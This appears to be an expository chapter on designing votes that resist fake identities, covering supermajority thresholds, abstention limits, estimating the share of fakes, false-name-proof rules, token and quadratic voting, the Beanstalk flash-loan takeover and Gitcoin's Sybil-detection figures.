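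If all voters are equally likely to favour change, they all prefer simple majority, even if they are all deeply conservative. However the vote splits, each voter is more likely to be on the larger side and so wants that side to win. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) also finds that simple majority is the only rule that would maintain itself when voters' opinions are independent and follow the same probabilities.

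Groups whose members prefer different rules are less stable. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, a group of five voters has no stable rule. The group uses the same rule for ordinary proposals and for changing the rule. Three voters want proposals to pass with two votes, one prefers three votes and one prefers four. If the rule is three votes, the first three voters lower it to two. But two votes are now enough to change the rule, so the other two voters can raise it again.

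When a group has a separate rule for amendments, at least one self-stable constitution always exists. Using simple majority for ordinary business and requiring unanimity to change that rule is self-stable in every group. The more familiar combination of simple majority and a two-thirds amendment rule is not always self-stable. Barberà and Jackson describe a group of 16 in which 11 voters almost always favour change and five almost never do. The 11 would vote to let proposals pass with less than a majority, and they are more than two-thirds of the group, so the amendment would pass.

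These results also assume a fixed set of voters, which Barberà and Jackson list among their simplifications. In another example, six voters usually favour change and four usually oppose it. A rule that requires seven votes for everything, including changes to the rule, is self-stable because the six are one vote short of lowering the threshold. If the group admits one more person who agrees with the six, those seven can lower it to four. Even the constitution that is stable in every fixed group fails if admissions and expulsions count as ordinary business, because a simple majority can expel everyone who disagrees and then amend the rules unanimously.

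## Voting rules that tolerate a limited share of fakes

A group that suspects fakes on its register can raise its voting threshold to allow for them without identifying them. The threshold in Keidar and colleagues' protocol, (*n* + *f*)/(2*n*), does this for up to *f* faulty participants, and the same reasoning applies to any vote. *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* applies it using the *Sybil share*, σ, the fraction of identities in the electorate that are Sybils. If ten of an association's 100 names are fake, σ is 10%. The association needs only an upper limit on σ, but the protection fails if the true share exceeds that limit.

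### Safety and liveness

Judging whether Sybils have overridden the genuine members requires a definition of those members' will. Shahaf and colleagues define it as whatever a familiar voting rule, the *base rule*, would choose if only genuine members voted. For a single proposal, the base rule is simple majority.

A voting rule is *safe* if it replaces the status quo only with something that the base rule could also have chosen from the genuine members' votes. Formally, let *V* be the whole electorate, *H* the genuine members, *r* the status quo, *R* the voting rule and *R*′ the base rule. *R* is safe if, whenever *R*(*V*) contains anything other than *r*, every winner in *R*(*V*) is also in *R*′(*H*). A rule has *liveness* if, however the Sybils vote, the genuine members can vote in a way that makes any given alternative win.

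These definitions favour the status quo, and any rule has to favour one side. Suppose one of 100 identities is fake and the vote is 50 to 50. If the fake voted "no", the genuine members favour the proposal by 50 to 49. If it voted "yes", they oppose the proposal by 50 to 49. The ballots are the same in both cases, so every rule gets one of them wrong. Shahaf and colleagues prefer to err towards the status quo, which also lets their rules avoid an impossibility result about voting under extra names. An association that wrongly votes against selling its hall can vote again next month, but it may never get the hall back after a sale.

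The status quo can serve this purpose because it is available in every vote. Shapiro and Talmon argue that it should stay on the ballot even when there are several proposals. If a town asks residents to choose among three new sites for its hospital, they should also be able to vote to keep the hospital where it is. Otherwise, whoever draws up the list has already decided that the hospital will move.

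Safety and liveness are both weaker guarantees than their names suggest. Sybils can keep the status quo in force against the wishes of most genuine members without violating safety. Liveness means only that genuine members can get the outcome they want if enough of them agree.

### A single proposal

Shahaf and colleagues' rule passes a motion if more than

1/2 + σ/2

of all identities vote for it. This is Keidar and colleagues' threshold with σ in place of *f*/*n*, and it is safe for the same reason. Even if every Sybil votes "yes", more than 1/2 − σ/2 of the electorate must be genuine members voting "yes", and that is more than half of the genuine members' share, 1 − σ.

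In the association with ten fakes among 100 names, a motion needs 56 votes, so at least 46 must come from the 90 genuine members, which is a majority of them. If 55 votes were enough, the fakes could pass a motion with the support of only 45 genuine members, exactly half.

Liveness requires the genuine members' share, 1 − σ, to exceed the threshold, so σ must again be below one-third. If Sybils make up a third or more of the electorate, the rule is still safe, but the Sybils can veto every change.

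Below that limit, the genuine members still need more than a bare majority of their own number to overcome the Sybils' opposition. Dividing the threshold by the genuine members' share of the electorate gives the majority they need:

(1/2 + σ/2)/(1 − σ) = 1/2 + σ/(1 − σ).

| Sybil share | "Yes" votes needed, as a share of all identities | Share of genuine members needed if every Sybil votes "no" |
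|---|---|---|
| 0% | More than 50% | More than 50% |
| 5% | More than 52.5% | More than 55.3% |
| 10% | More than 55% | More than 61.1% |
| 20% | More than 60% | More than 75% |
| 30% | More than 65% | More than 92.9% |

Shahaf and colleagues call the requirement "quite reasonable" when 10% of voters are Sybils, and many associations already require as much for important decisions. At 20%, however, the Sybils can block a change that three-quarters of the genuine members want.

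A group with no estimate of σ could require more than two-thirds of all identities. The formula gives that threshold when σ is one-third, so it is also safe for any smaller share, and the genuine members can reach it on their own whenever they make up more than two-thirds of the electorate. When there are few fakes, this rule makes change harder than it needs to be. If there are none, a motion still needs more than two-thirds of the members instead of more than half. A three-quarters threshold would be safe for Sybil shares of up to a half, but it has liveness only below a quarter.

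### Several proposals

When there are several options, Shahaf and colleagues start from the *Condorcet winner*, an option that would beat each of the others in a two-way vote. There may be no such option, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Their base rule discards any option that fails to beat the status quo, then elects the Condorcet winner among the rest, or keeps the status quo if there isn't one. The Sybil-resilient version requires more than 1/2 + σ/2 of the vote in each two-way contest, instead of a simple majority.

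A meeting can carry this out by a show of hands, using a procedure adapted from one that Ramon Llull described in 1299. Members first vote on each option against the status quo and discard those that fall short. The status quo then starts as the provisional winner, and members compare the surviving options with the provisional winner in turn, replacing it only when a challenger gets the required supermajority. The final provisional winner must also beat any surviving options it has not yet faced, or the status quo stays.

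This procedure is not always safe, because Sybils can get a popular option discarded in the first round. Suppose the village association has 90 genuine members and ten Sybils, and is choosing between a new roof, a new kitchen and doing nothing. The voters rank the options as follows:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 genuine members | Roof | Kitchen | Nothing |
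| 4 genuine members | Roof | Nothing | Kitchen |
| 36 genuine members | Nothing | Roof | Kitchen |
| 10 Sybils | Kitchen | Nothing | Roof |

With σ at 10%, an option needs more than 55 votes. The roof gets 54 against doing nothing, so the meeting discards it. The kitchen gets 60 and wins, even though all 90 genuine members prefer the roof to the kitchen and the base rule would have chosen the roof from their votes. Requiring the winner to beat every option on the ballot, including the discarded ones, would prevent this. The kitchen would then lose to the roof, and the association would do nothing. One can read the paper's definition of a winner as including this requirement, but its procedure and its proof of safety compare only the surviving options.

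With or without the remedy, the rule can produce an outcome that few people want. If 70 of the 100 voters prefer the kitchen to nothing and 65 prefer the roof to nothing, but the kitchen beats the roof by only 54 to 46, the association builds neither. Shapiro and Talmon note that their conservative rule keeps the status quo whenever there is no Condorcet winner, even if every voter ranks the status quo last. They also describe a permissive version that would elect one of the options that beat the status quo.

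### Setting a number

Groups also vote on numbers, such as a membership fee. If each member names an ideal fee and prefers fees closer to it, the median is the natural choice, because no other fee would beat it in a two-way vote. But a single Sybil can shift the median, and nobody can tell in which direction. Shahaf and colleagues therefore try only to update an existing number, rather than choose one from scratch.

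If the median of all the votes is above the current value, the rule removes the top σ share of the votes and takes the median again, to guard against the worst case, in which every Sybil voted for a very high number. If the new median is still above the current value, the group adopts it. Otherwise nothing changes. If the first median is below the current value, the rule removes the lowest σ share in the same way. When the number of votes is even, the current value counts as an extra vote to break the tie.

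Suppose the fee is £20 and eight genuine members vote for £15, £20, £22, £24, £25, £26, £28 and £30. Their median, with the tie-breaker, is £24. Two Sybils vote for £500, which raises the median to £25. With σ at 20%, the rule removes the two highest votes and sets the fee at £24, the fee the genuine members alone would have chosen. If the Sybils vote for £0 instead, the rule removes the votes for £28 and £30, and the median of the remaining votes falls to £20. The fee therefore stays at £20, so the Sybils have blocked an increase but could not lower the fee.

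Shahaf and colleagues prove that no safe rule can move further towards the median than this one. They also describe a simpler rule that moves only to the nearest vote on the side the supermajority prefers. It would set the fee at £22 in the case where the Sybils name £500. Both rules are safe, and both have liveness while σ is below one-third.

### Members who do not vote

These rules assume that everybody votes. Whoever controls the sybils has an obvious reason to vote with them, but genuine members may not bother to vote. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Low Voter Turnout* (Meir, Talmon and colleagues, 2022), the published version of *Safe Voting*, adds the *abstention share*, μ, the number of genuine members who do not vote divided by the number of identities in the electorate. The paper's remedy is to add virtual votes for the status quo to the count and then apply an ordinary voting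 rule. In a yes-or-no vote, "yes" must therefore lead by more than the number of virtual votes.

For example, an electorate might have 1,000 identities, of which 150 are Sybils and 200 are genuine members who abstain. The other 650 genuine members and all the Sybils vote, casting 800 votes. The group adds 360 virtual votes for the status quo, for a total of 1,160, so a proposal needs at least 581 votes to have a majority.

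The rule is safe in this case. At most 150 of the 581 "yes" votes are fake, so at least 431 come from genuine members. That is a majority of all 850 genuine members, even if all 200 who did not vote opposed the proposal. The rule also has liveness, because the 650 active genuine members can provide 581 votes on their own. But if the Sybils all vote "no", a proposal needs the support of 89% of the genuine members who vote.

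The number of virtual votes could be anywhere from 350 to just under 500. With fewer than 350, the Sybils could pass a proposal without the support of a majority of genuine members. With 500, a proposal would need more than 650 votes, and the active genuine members do not have that many.

The general condition follows from the same two requirements. For safety, the "yes" votes must exceed the Sybils plus half of the genuine members, which is 1/2 + σ/2 of the electorate, as before. For liveness, the active genuine members, who make up 1 − σ − μ of the electorate, must be able to exceed that threshold:

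1 − σ − μ > 1/2 + σ/2, or 3σ + 2μ < 1.

In the example, the left side of the last inequality is 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85, which is below 1. Sybils count for more than abstainers because each one takes a potential "yes" vote away from the genuine side and raises the threshold by half a vote.

The condition is less strict if abstention is random, so that members who don't vote would have voted in the same proportions as those who do. In a large group, a majority among the genuine members who vote is then good evidence of a majority among all genuine members. The number of virtual votes only has to match the number of Sybils, and the condition becomes 3σ + μ < 1. In the example, 150 virtual votes are enough, and a proposal needs 476 votes instead of 581.

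For a yes-or-no question, a group could get the worst-case protection without virtual votes by requiring more than 575 "yes" votes from the register of 1,000, whatever the turnout. Their advantage is that Meir and colleagues can combine them with other voting rules. In the membership fee example, adding two votes for £20 and taking the ordinary median gives £24, the same result as removing the two highest votes.

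Computer scientists have found the same condition for machines that must agree despite faults. *A PoW-less Bitcoin with Certified Byzantine Consensus* (2022) requires 3*F*<sub>B</sub> + 2*F*<sub>C</sub> + 1 machines to withstand *F*<sub>B</sub> machines that may do anything and *F*<sub>C</sub> that stop working. The first kind corresponds to Sybils and the second to abstainers. *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (2023) gives bounds on the voting threshold that imply the same weights of three and two.

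### Why no rule can do better

Meir and colleagues prove that the limit applies to every possible voting rule. The proof describes two situations that produce identical ballots but should have different results.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 identities are Sybils and 200 genuine members abstain, so that 3σ + 2μ = 1. The vote is 600 "yes" to 200 "no". In the first situation, Sybils cast all 200 "no" votes, and every genuine member who voted wants the change. Liveness requires the proposal to pass, since the genuine members can do no more than vote for it unanimously.

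In the second situation, the Sybils are among the 600 who voted "yes". Only 400 genuine members voted for the proposal, 200 voted against it, and the 200 who abstained also oppose it. The genuine members are therefore split 400 to 400, so there is no majority for change and safety requires the proposal to fail. A voting rule depends only on the ballots, which are the same in both situations, so it must break one of the two guarantees. With more Sybils or more abstainers, the second situation would have a majority against the proposal. If abstention is random, the abstainers no longer all oppose the proposal, and the same argument gives the limit of 3σ + μ = 1.

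The condition requires the sum to be strictly less than 1, but it is exactly 1 in both of the paper's own illustrations, which pair 20% Sybils with 20% abstention and 10% Sybils with 35% abstention. With 1,000 identities, the first pair leaves 600 active genuine members when a safe rule needs 601 votes, and the second leaves 550 when it needs 551. The symbol τ also means different things in the paper's two rules, so a value for one does not carry over to the other. It is clearer to give the number of votes. In the earlier example, the 360 virtual votes are 45% of the votes cast but raise the threshold only 22.5 percentage points above half.

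In the worst case, the condition requires more than half of the register to vote even when there are no Sybils, and many real electorates fall short of that. Meir (2025), in *Tyranny of the Minority in Social Choice*, collected typical turnouts of 73% for US company boards, 52–62% for US presidential elections and 1–14% for participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. If Sybils always vote, a group with a turnout of 73% could tolerate a Sybil share of up to about 15%, and one with a turnout of 52–62% could tolerate up to 1–8%, depending on the turnout. For participatory budgeting, no rule can give both guarantees in the worst case. If abstention were random, a turnout of 14% would allow a Sybil share of just under 5%.

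Abstention is closer to random in some votes than in others. Meir cites research on Swiss referendums suggesting that higher turnout would probably not change their results, but also evidence that some age, racial and income groups are much more likely than others to vote on participatory budgets. A group that relies on the weaker condition should therefore check whether abstention among its own members is close to random.

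One of Meir's suggestions for raising turnout is to let a small random sample of members decide, since each has more influence and so more reason to vote. On average, the sample contains the same share of Sybils as the register, but a small sample may contain a much larger share by chance. If 15% of a large register is fake, a random sample of 20 has about a 2% chance of being more than one-third fake.

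### Can a group estimate its share of fakes?

A group can tell from its register how many people did not vote, but it has to estimate σ, the share of fakes. Shahaf and colleagues suggest sampling voters at random, judging whether each is genuine, for example from a Facebook profile, and adding a margin for error. If five out of 100 sampled voters are fake, the group can be 95% confident that σ is below about 10%, and set its threshold at 55%.

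That margin covers bad luck in the sample but not mistakes in judging the people in it. Medical researchers have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an unreliable test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, describe the usual correction. Let α be the probability that the check flags a fake, and β the probability that it clears a genuine member. The share of the sample that it flags is then

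ασ + (1 − β)(1 − σ),

and solving for σ gives

σ = (share flagged + β − 1)/(α + β − 1).

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of fakes and wrongly flag 5% of genuine members. If they flag 10.5% of a sample, the formula gives a Sybil share of 10%. With a sample of 400, the standard error is just under three percentage points, so the estimate is accurate enough to be useful.

If the fakes improve and reviewers catch only 15% of them, reviewers will flag 6% of the sample at the same Sybil share of 10%. A group that believes its reviewers catch 60% would then calculate a Sybil share of under 2% and lower its threshold just as the fakes became harder to spot. Even if the group knew the true catch rate, the standard error would be about 12 points. If reviewers flag fakes no more often than genuine members, the denominator is zero. Edwards and colleagues explain that the share flagged then contains no information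 about the true share, however large the sample.

Some evidence suggests that checks based on appearance are close to this point. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 1,054 participants to judge news texts written by people and by six language models. The participants could not reliably tell which were which, even when the text came from small models that anyone can download. A news article reveals less than a member's profile and history, but a profile can be faked too. In the *SimSpark* (2025) experiment, regular social media users had difficulty telling simulated users from real ones. They did better when the researchers removed the simulated users' daily lives or social habits, so a plausible background made the fakes more convincing.

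The correction also requires measuring α by trying the check on identities already known to be fake. Those are usually the ones that somebody has caught, so the check will seem better than it is. Researchers had this difficulty when counting automated accounts on Twitter. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) put the share at up to 15%, but acknowledged that the figure depends heavily on the definition of a bot and on how sophisticated the bots are, and that the best might fool human reviewers too. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) criticises later work that used a popular detection tool. The tool scores each account, and researchers who expect many bots choose a lower cut-off and so find more, which the paper calls "a textbook example of circular reasoning".

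Even companies with far more data than any association find it hard to estimate their share of fake accounts. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to US regulators, estimates that less than 5% of daily users consist solely of accounts that break Meta's rules, such as bots and spam. Staff reviewed a limited sample of accounts and applied "significant judgment", and the estimate rose after the company changed its method. The estimate leaves out anyone with at least one acceptable account, so it misses a real person's extra accounts, which would be Sybils in a vote. Meta says that matching several accounts to one person is very difficult at its scale.

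Sampling is more promising when the group has a reliable check that is too much work to use on everyone. An association with 10,000 members could not interview them all in person, but it could interview 100. It would have to count everyone who failed to appear as a possible fake, and in a group with low turnout, those absentees might be most of the sample. An interview also confirms that a person exists but not that they hold only one membership, so the association would need to compare the people it meets with the rest of the register.

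### When the estimate is wrong

A group can let everyone vote and set its threshold at 1/2 + *s*/2, where *s* is the share of identities it assumes are Sybils. The rule is safe only if the true share is no higher than *s*. If the group assumes 10% but the true share is 20%, the threshold is 55% of all identities and the Sybils supply 20 points of that. They need just over 35 more points from the genuine members, who make up 80% of the electorate, so a proposal can pass with the support of 44% of them. If the true share is 30%, 36% of the genuine members are enough. A small underestimate therefore lets the Sybils pass only proposals that nearly half the genuine members already support.

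Overestimating the share of Sybils makes change harder. If the group assumes 30% when the true share is 10%, a change needs the support of 72% of genuine members to overcome the Sybils, instead of 61%. Liveness fails only when the true share reaches (1 − *s*)/2, which is 45% if the group assumes 10% and 35% if it assumes 30%. A cautious group therefore has reason to guess high, provided it can accept fewer changes.

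If the group publishes a threshold based on a sample taken in January, an attacker can also respond by registering more fake names before the vote in June. Closing the register before taking the sample prevents this for one vote. Keeping σ low as the group grows requires further measures, such as admission through a network of trust.

### When the status quo is not safe

All these rules rest on the assumption that keeping things as they are is harmless. Shapiro and Talmon call this outcome "safe, albeit conservative". The assumption is usually right for a proposal to sell a hall or spend savings, but wrong when delay causes damage. If the hall's roof is leaking, or a thief is emptying a blockchain organisation's treasury, a group that needs 89% of its active members to agree on a response may lose more through delay than the Sybils could have taken by winning a vote.

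The status quo also depends on how the rules are written. Suppose an association's fee stays at £20 until the members change it. Sybils who want to abolish the fee need a supermajority. If the fee instead lapses every year unless the members renew it, the same Sybils only have to block the renewal. Safety, as Shahaf and colleagues define it, protects whichever outcome follows from a failed vote, so an attacker may find it easier to get an expiry date into the rules than to win the later vote.

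Some decisions have no obvious status quo, such as who should fill a post when an officer's term ends. Shapiro and Talmon mention a proposal by Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, to add a fictitious protest candidate to the ballot and annul the election if no real candidate beats it. But someone must do the work until the next election. If that is the outgoing officer, Sybils can try to keep the officer in place by voting for the fictitious candidate.

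An association may also adopt these rules too late. If Sybils changed its constitution while it still decided by simple majority, their version is the status quo, and a supermajority rule protects it. In the example with 1,000 identities, 581 of the 650 genuine members who vote would have to support undoing the change.

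## Voting rules under which extra names gain nothing

To set a threshold that allows for Sybils, a group needs an upper limit on their share of the electorate, which is hard to estimate. It can instead design the vote so that nobody has a reason to cast more than one ballot. A voting rule is *false-name-proof* if no voter can get a better result by voting under extra names, however everyone else votes. A group with such a rule would not need to know how many of its members might be tempted to cheat.

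Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, compare false-name-proofness with *strategy-proofness*, an older requirement that no voter can gain by misstating their preferences. A majority vote between two options is strategy-proof, because voting for the option you like less can only help that option win. But it is not false-name-proof, because a voter can gain by using extra names. If two members of a club want to keep its old logo and a third wants a new one, the third can vote three times and win.

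A safe voting rule stops Sybils from overriding the genuine members, but people may still gain by creating them. Under a 55% threshold, for instance, each extra "no" vote makes a motion harder to pass. A false-name-proof rule removes that gain, though it may do so by making the outcome depend very little on the votes.

### Unanimity or chance

Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified every voting rule that is false-name-proof, treats all options alike, and never lets a voter do better by not voting. The rules may involve chance, so each one gives every option a probability of winning.

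With two options, A and B, these conditions leave little choice. Let *P*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that A wins with *a* votes for A and *b* for B. Once A has at least one vote, another vote for A cannot raise *P*, or an A supporter who had already voted would cast it under a false name. It cannot lower *P* either, or an A supporter would do better to stay at home. *P* is therefore the same for every *a* from 1 upward and, by the same argument, for every *b* from 1 upward. So whenever both options have a vote,

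*P*(*a*, *b*) = *P*(1, 1) = 1/2,

because a rule that treats the options alike must give each an even chance when the vote is one to one.

That leaves only votes in which everyone agrees. Under the most responsive rule, called the *unanimity rule*, an option wins if it gets every vote, and otherwise a coin toss decides.

Suppose a ten-person committee is voting on a new roof. If all ten want it, they get it. If they disagree, they toss a coin, so the odds are the same whether nine members want the roof or only one does. A lone dissenter has no reason to invent more names, because one vote is enough to force the toss.

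The unanimity rule does not protect a group from outsiders. If all ten genuine members oppose the roof, an outsider who gets one false name onto the register can give the motion a 50% chance of passing. False-name-proofness means that a voter gains nothing by voting several times instead of once, so it offers no protection against someone who should not have a vote at all. A group willing to favour the status quo could treat every disagreement as a "no", but the outsider could then veto any motion.

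With three or more options, the best available rule draws two of them at random and applies the unanimity rule to that pair. Conitzer's theorem also allows rules that sometimes choose at random regardless of the votes, but these are even less responsive. Even if all ten members rank the roof first, the draw can leave it out, so it wins only two thirds of the time with three options and 20% of the time with ten.

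Under other lotteries, extra names do help. Drawing one ballot at random and adopting the choice on it is strategy-proof, but a lone dissenter among ten voters could raise their chance of winning from 10% to 53% by adding nine false names, which would give them ten of the 19 ballots.

### Putting a price on extra votes

Conitzer's theorem assumes that extra votes cost nothing. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, instead assume that each voter's first vote is free and every further vote costs *c*, on a scale where winning is worth 1. If winning is worth £100 to a member and another account costs £15 in money and effort, *c* is 0.15, and the member will add a vote only if it raises the chance of winning by more than 15 percentage points.

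The rule can therefore let the leading side's chance rise by *c* for each vote in its lead. If A has *a* votes and B has *b*, with *a* at least as large as *b* and at least one vote on each side, then

*P*(A wins) = 1/2 + *c*(*a* − *b*), up to a maximum of 1.

An option that every voter supports still wins with certainty. Wagman and Conitzer prove that no false-name-proof rule meeting the same conditions follows the majority more closely. If *c* is at least one half, their rule is majority rule. If *c* is 0.15, a lead of four votes guarantees victory, and if *c* is 0.01, a lead of 50 is needed. If voters form their preferences independently, the lead in a large electorate will probably exceed any fixed number, so the chance that the majority wins approaches 100% as the electorate grows.

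However, the cost has to deter the voter with the most to gain. If the motion is worth £10,000 to one member, the same £15 account gives a *c* of only 0.0015, and the leading side is certain to win only if it is at least 334 votes ahead.

Voters can also share the cost of extra votes. Suppose the vote is tied at two each and *c* is 0.15. If both A supporters each add a vote, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each of them gains 0.30 for a cost of 0.15. To prevent this, an extra vote must have less effect when more people could share its cost. If the leading side has *k* votes, one more can add at most *c*/*k* to its chance. The table gives the probability that a motion passes in a ten-person vote under each rule.

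| Votes for and against | Majority rule | Extra votes are free | Extra votes cost 0.15 | Extra votes cost 0.15 and allies share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 9–1 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 91% |
| 8–2 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 74% |
| 7–3 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 64% |
| 6–4 | 100% | 50% | 80% | 57% |
| 5–5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A larger electorate does not solve the problem of shared costs. With *c* at 0.1 and a vote of 600 to 300, the larger side would win only 57% of the time. The favourable result for large electorates therefore holds only if cheats act alone, which a faction trying to capture an association is unlikely to do.

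### Checking some voters, or using their links

A group that can verify identities may not need to verify all of them. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a method in which the organisers collect the votes first and then verify just enough voters on the winning side to outnumber the losing side. If a motion leads by 60 to 40, the organisers ask 41 of the 60 supporters to prove who they are. If all 41 do, the motion passes, because 41 real people outnumber the 40 names on the other side, however many of those are fake. If some don't respond, the organisers delete those votes and start again with the rest.

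Someone who voted under several names can pass the check under only one of them, so the extra names gain nothing. For every set of votes that one person could have profited from casting, the organisers must check at least two of the votes. This means 59 of the 100 voters don't have to be checked, but the method still depends on a reliable check, and a genuine member who misses the email loses their vote.

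In *False-Name-Proofness in Social Networks*, Conitzer, Immorlica and colleagues (2010) use the links between accounts instead. Like SybilGuard, their method relies on honest people's reluctance to vouch for strangers. If 20 accounts are linked to the organisers' trusted accounts only through one member's account, the organisers exclude all 20. If they think that up to *k* people might conspire, they exclude every account that could be cut off from the trusted ones by removing *k* others.

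One round of exclusions is not enough, because links from a cheat's excluded fake accounts may have made a friend's account look well connected and so kept it in the electorate. The organisers therefore have to repeat the test on the remaining accounts until it excludes nobody else. This method allows an ordinary majority vote, but newcomers and people with few friends in the group may lose their votes.

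### Measuring how often a rule fails

A group can also accept that some people will cheat and ask how often an ordinary majority vote still gives the right answer. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* (Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer, 2012) models each voter as having a random number of identities. The organisers can influence the odds, for example by making people solve a puzzle before they register. The paper gives a criterion for comparing such measures and a statistical test of whether the declared winner is likely to be the right one.

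In a model of this kind, the average number of votes per person matters less than how unevenly the extra votes are spread. Suppose 520 of 1,000 voters support a motion and 480 oppose it. If one voter in ten casts five votes and the others cast one, the average is 1.4 votes per person and the motion passes about 93% of the time. If one voter in a hundred casts 41 votes instead, the average is the same but the motion passes only about 67% of the time. Extra votes on opposite sides tend to cancel out when many people cheat a little, but may not when a few people cheat a lot. Bulk registration is therefore a greater concern than the occasional second account.

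But this assumes that both sides cheat at the same rate. If everyone else is honest, a single opponent with 42 votes defeats the motion by 521 to 520.

### Votes in proportion to stake

Blockchain organisations commonly avoid the problem by counting tradable tokens instead of people. A member with 100 tokens has 100 votes, whether the tokens are in one account or split among 100 accounts.

Token voting gives up political equality. A member with 1,000 tokens outvotes nine members with 100 each, and someone who can't afford any has no vote. The threshold formula still applies, with tokens in place of people. If a decision requires more than two-thirds of the votes, an outsider needs more than twice as many tokens as everyone else casts. Those tokens may be worth a great deal of money, but the outsider may need them only briefly.

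In April 2022 an attacker used borrowed money to take over Beanstalk, a blockchain project that issued a currency meant to be worth one dollar. People who deposited money in the project received votes, and a two-thirds majority could carry out an emergency proposal one day after its submission. On 16 April the attacker submitted a proposal to transfer the project's funds to themselves. The next day they borrowed about $1 billion through a *flash loan*, which is taken out and repaid within a single blockchain transaction. In that transaction they deposited the money, received more than two-thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, emptied the treasury and repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, and the attacker kept a little under $80 million.

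The attacker did not need false names, so checking identities would not have changed the count. Counting only deposits held when the proposal was submitted would have excluded the flash loan, which was taken out a day later. It would not have stopped someone who took out an ordinary loan for two days. *Mechanisms to Prevent Sybil Attacks in On-Chain Quadratic Funding Grants* raises the same objection to requiring a refundable deposit of one ether, a cryptocurrency, for each voting account. An attacker could borrow ten ether to open ten accounts, while an honest person without one ether could not vote.

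### When splitting pays

Quadratic voting is meant to let people express how much they care without giving the rich so much power. Each voter has a budget of credits, and casting *v* votes on a question costs *v*² credits. One vote costs one credit, two cost four and ten cost 100. Someone with 100 times as many credits as a neighbour can therefore buy only ten times as many votes.

Quadratic voting works only if each person has one account. A voter with 100 credits in a single account can buy ten votes. If the voter splits those credits equally among 100 accounts, each account can buy one vote, for a total of 100. In general, dividing a fixed number of credits equally among *k* accounts multiplies the votes by √*k*. If the organisers give every new account its own free credits, the votes rise in proportion to *k*.

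If a voting rule gives large holdings less than proportional weight, their owners can gain votes by splitting them among several accounts. A rule that gives large holdings more than proportional weight encourages people to pool what they own. Only strict proportionality makes the number of accounts irrelevant, so a group that weights votes by wealth cannot reduce the advantage of the rich without finding out who owns which account.

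Quadratic funding applies the same idea to grants. The public donates to projects, and a sponsor adds money from a matching pool. In the basic formula, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. One donation of $100 gives (√100)² = $100, so the project gets no matching money. A hundred donations of $1 give 100² = $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pool. The formula is meant to reward broad support, but one person can get the same match by splitting $100 across 100 accounts. When the pool is too small to pay every match in full, fake donors also reduce the matching money other projects receive.

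Gitcoin is a platform that uses quadratic funding to support open-source software and other public goods. In *Knowledge Transfer*, a 2022 post, its founder proposed valuing each identity at what it would cost to forge. In the post's example, a Twitter account adds $0.10 to that value, an account with the identity network BrightID adds $10, and a registration with Proof of Humanity adds $100. Gitcoin could then safely allocate up to $110.10 in matching money based on an identity with all three.

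The limit has to apply to each identity, because an attacker can profit without forging every identity in the system. The post's other suggestion, comparing the cost of forging all of them with the whole matching pool, doesn't prevent this. Suppose each identity costs $100 to forge and the pool pays matches in full. Someone with one real account and 199 forged ones spends $19,900 on forgeries. If they give $1 from each account to their own project, they collect $39,800 in matching money. The founder also warns that pricing identities this way could leave only rich people with identities that count.

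### Gitcoin's experience

Gitcoin publishes unusually detailed figures on Sybils. After each funding round, its staff flagged suspicious accounts and excluded those accounts' donations from the matching calculation. The table covers rounds held in 2021 and 2022. It combines counts from Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report* with estimates from its *GR14 Governance Brief*, which are based on human reviews of random samples of accounts.

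| Round | Donors flagged as Sybils | Estimated Sybil share of donors | Flagged donors' share of the money given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5.1% | 6.4% | — |
| 12 | 29.7% | 16.4% | 22.1% |
| 13 | 12.4% | 14.1% | 4.7% |
| 14 | 35.9% | 22.1% | 19.4% |
| 15 | 23.1% | — | 17.2% |

In Gitcoin's round 15, flagged accounts made a third of all donations but gave only 17% of the money, as one would expect under a formula that rewards many small donations. When Gitcoin excluded these accounts, 26 projects lost more than $1,000 in matching money and 68 gained more than $1,000. Gitcoin took this as a sign that a few bad actors had diverted money from many projects.

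Gitcoin attributed much of the increase in round 14 to "airdrop farming", in which people donate from many accounts in the hope that a project will later give free tokens to its supporters. These fake donors distorted the matching even when they weren't after the matching pool.

The number of flagged accounts is a poor measure of the number of fakes. In round 14 Gitcoin flagged 16,073 accounts but estimated that only about 9,900 donors were Sybils. Even if it caught them all, about 38% of the flagged accounts belonged to genuine donors. Gitcoin had cut its human reviews from 12,000 in the previous round to 3,000, saving between $10,000 and $15,000. It said this was one cause of the excess. The estimate is also weak because it depends on reviewers' ability to recognise a fake.

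Gitcoin nevertheless preferred detection to strict entry checks. Its brief gives a hypothetical example of 100 accounts, 20 of them fake. If strict checks fully verify only 20 people and partly verify another 20, at least 40 genuine people have no say. If Gitcoin instead admits everyone and then removes 15 suspects, two of them wrongly, seven fakes remain but 78 of the 80 genuine people keep their influence. In practice, Gitcoin's detection was far less precise in round 14, but the entry checks of the time were not reliable either. According to Gitcoin's *Insights from GR15 Identity analysis*, 58% of the accounts flagged in round 15 held a Gitcoin Passport, a collection of credentials meant to show that a donor was a real person.

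Gitcoin has since changed the matching formula. Its *GG23 Sybil Resistance Strategy* describes connection-oriented cluster matching, which reduces the influence of donors who support the same set of projects. If the formula treated 100 accounts with identical donations of $1 as a single donor of $100, their project would receive no matching money, so the extra names would gain nothing. An attacker can avoid this by varying the donations, but must then give some money to other people's projects.

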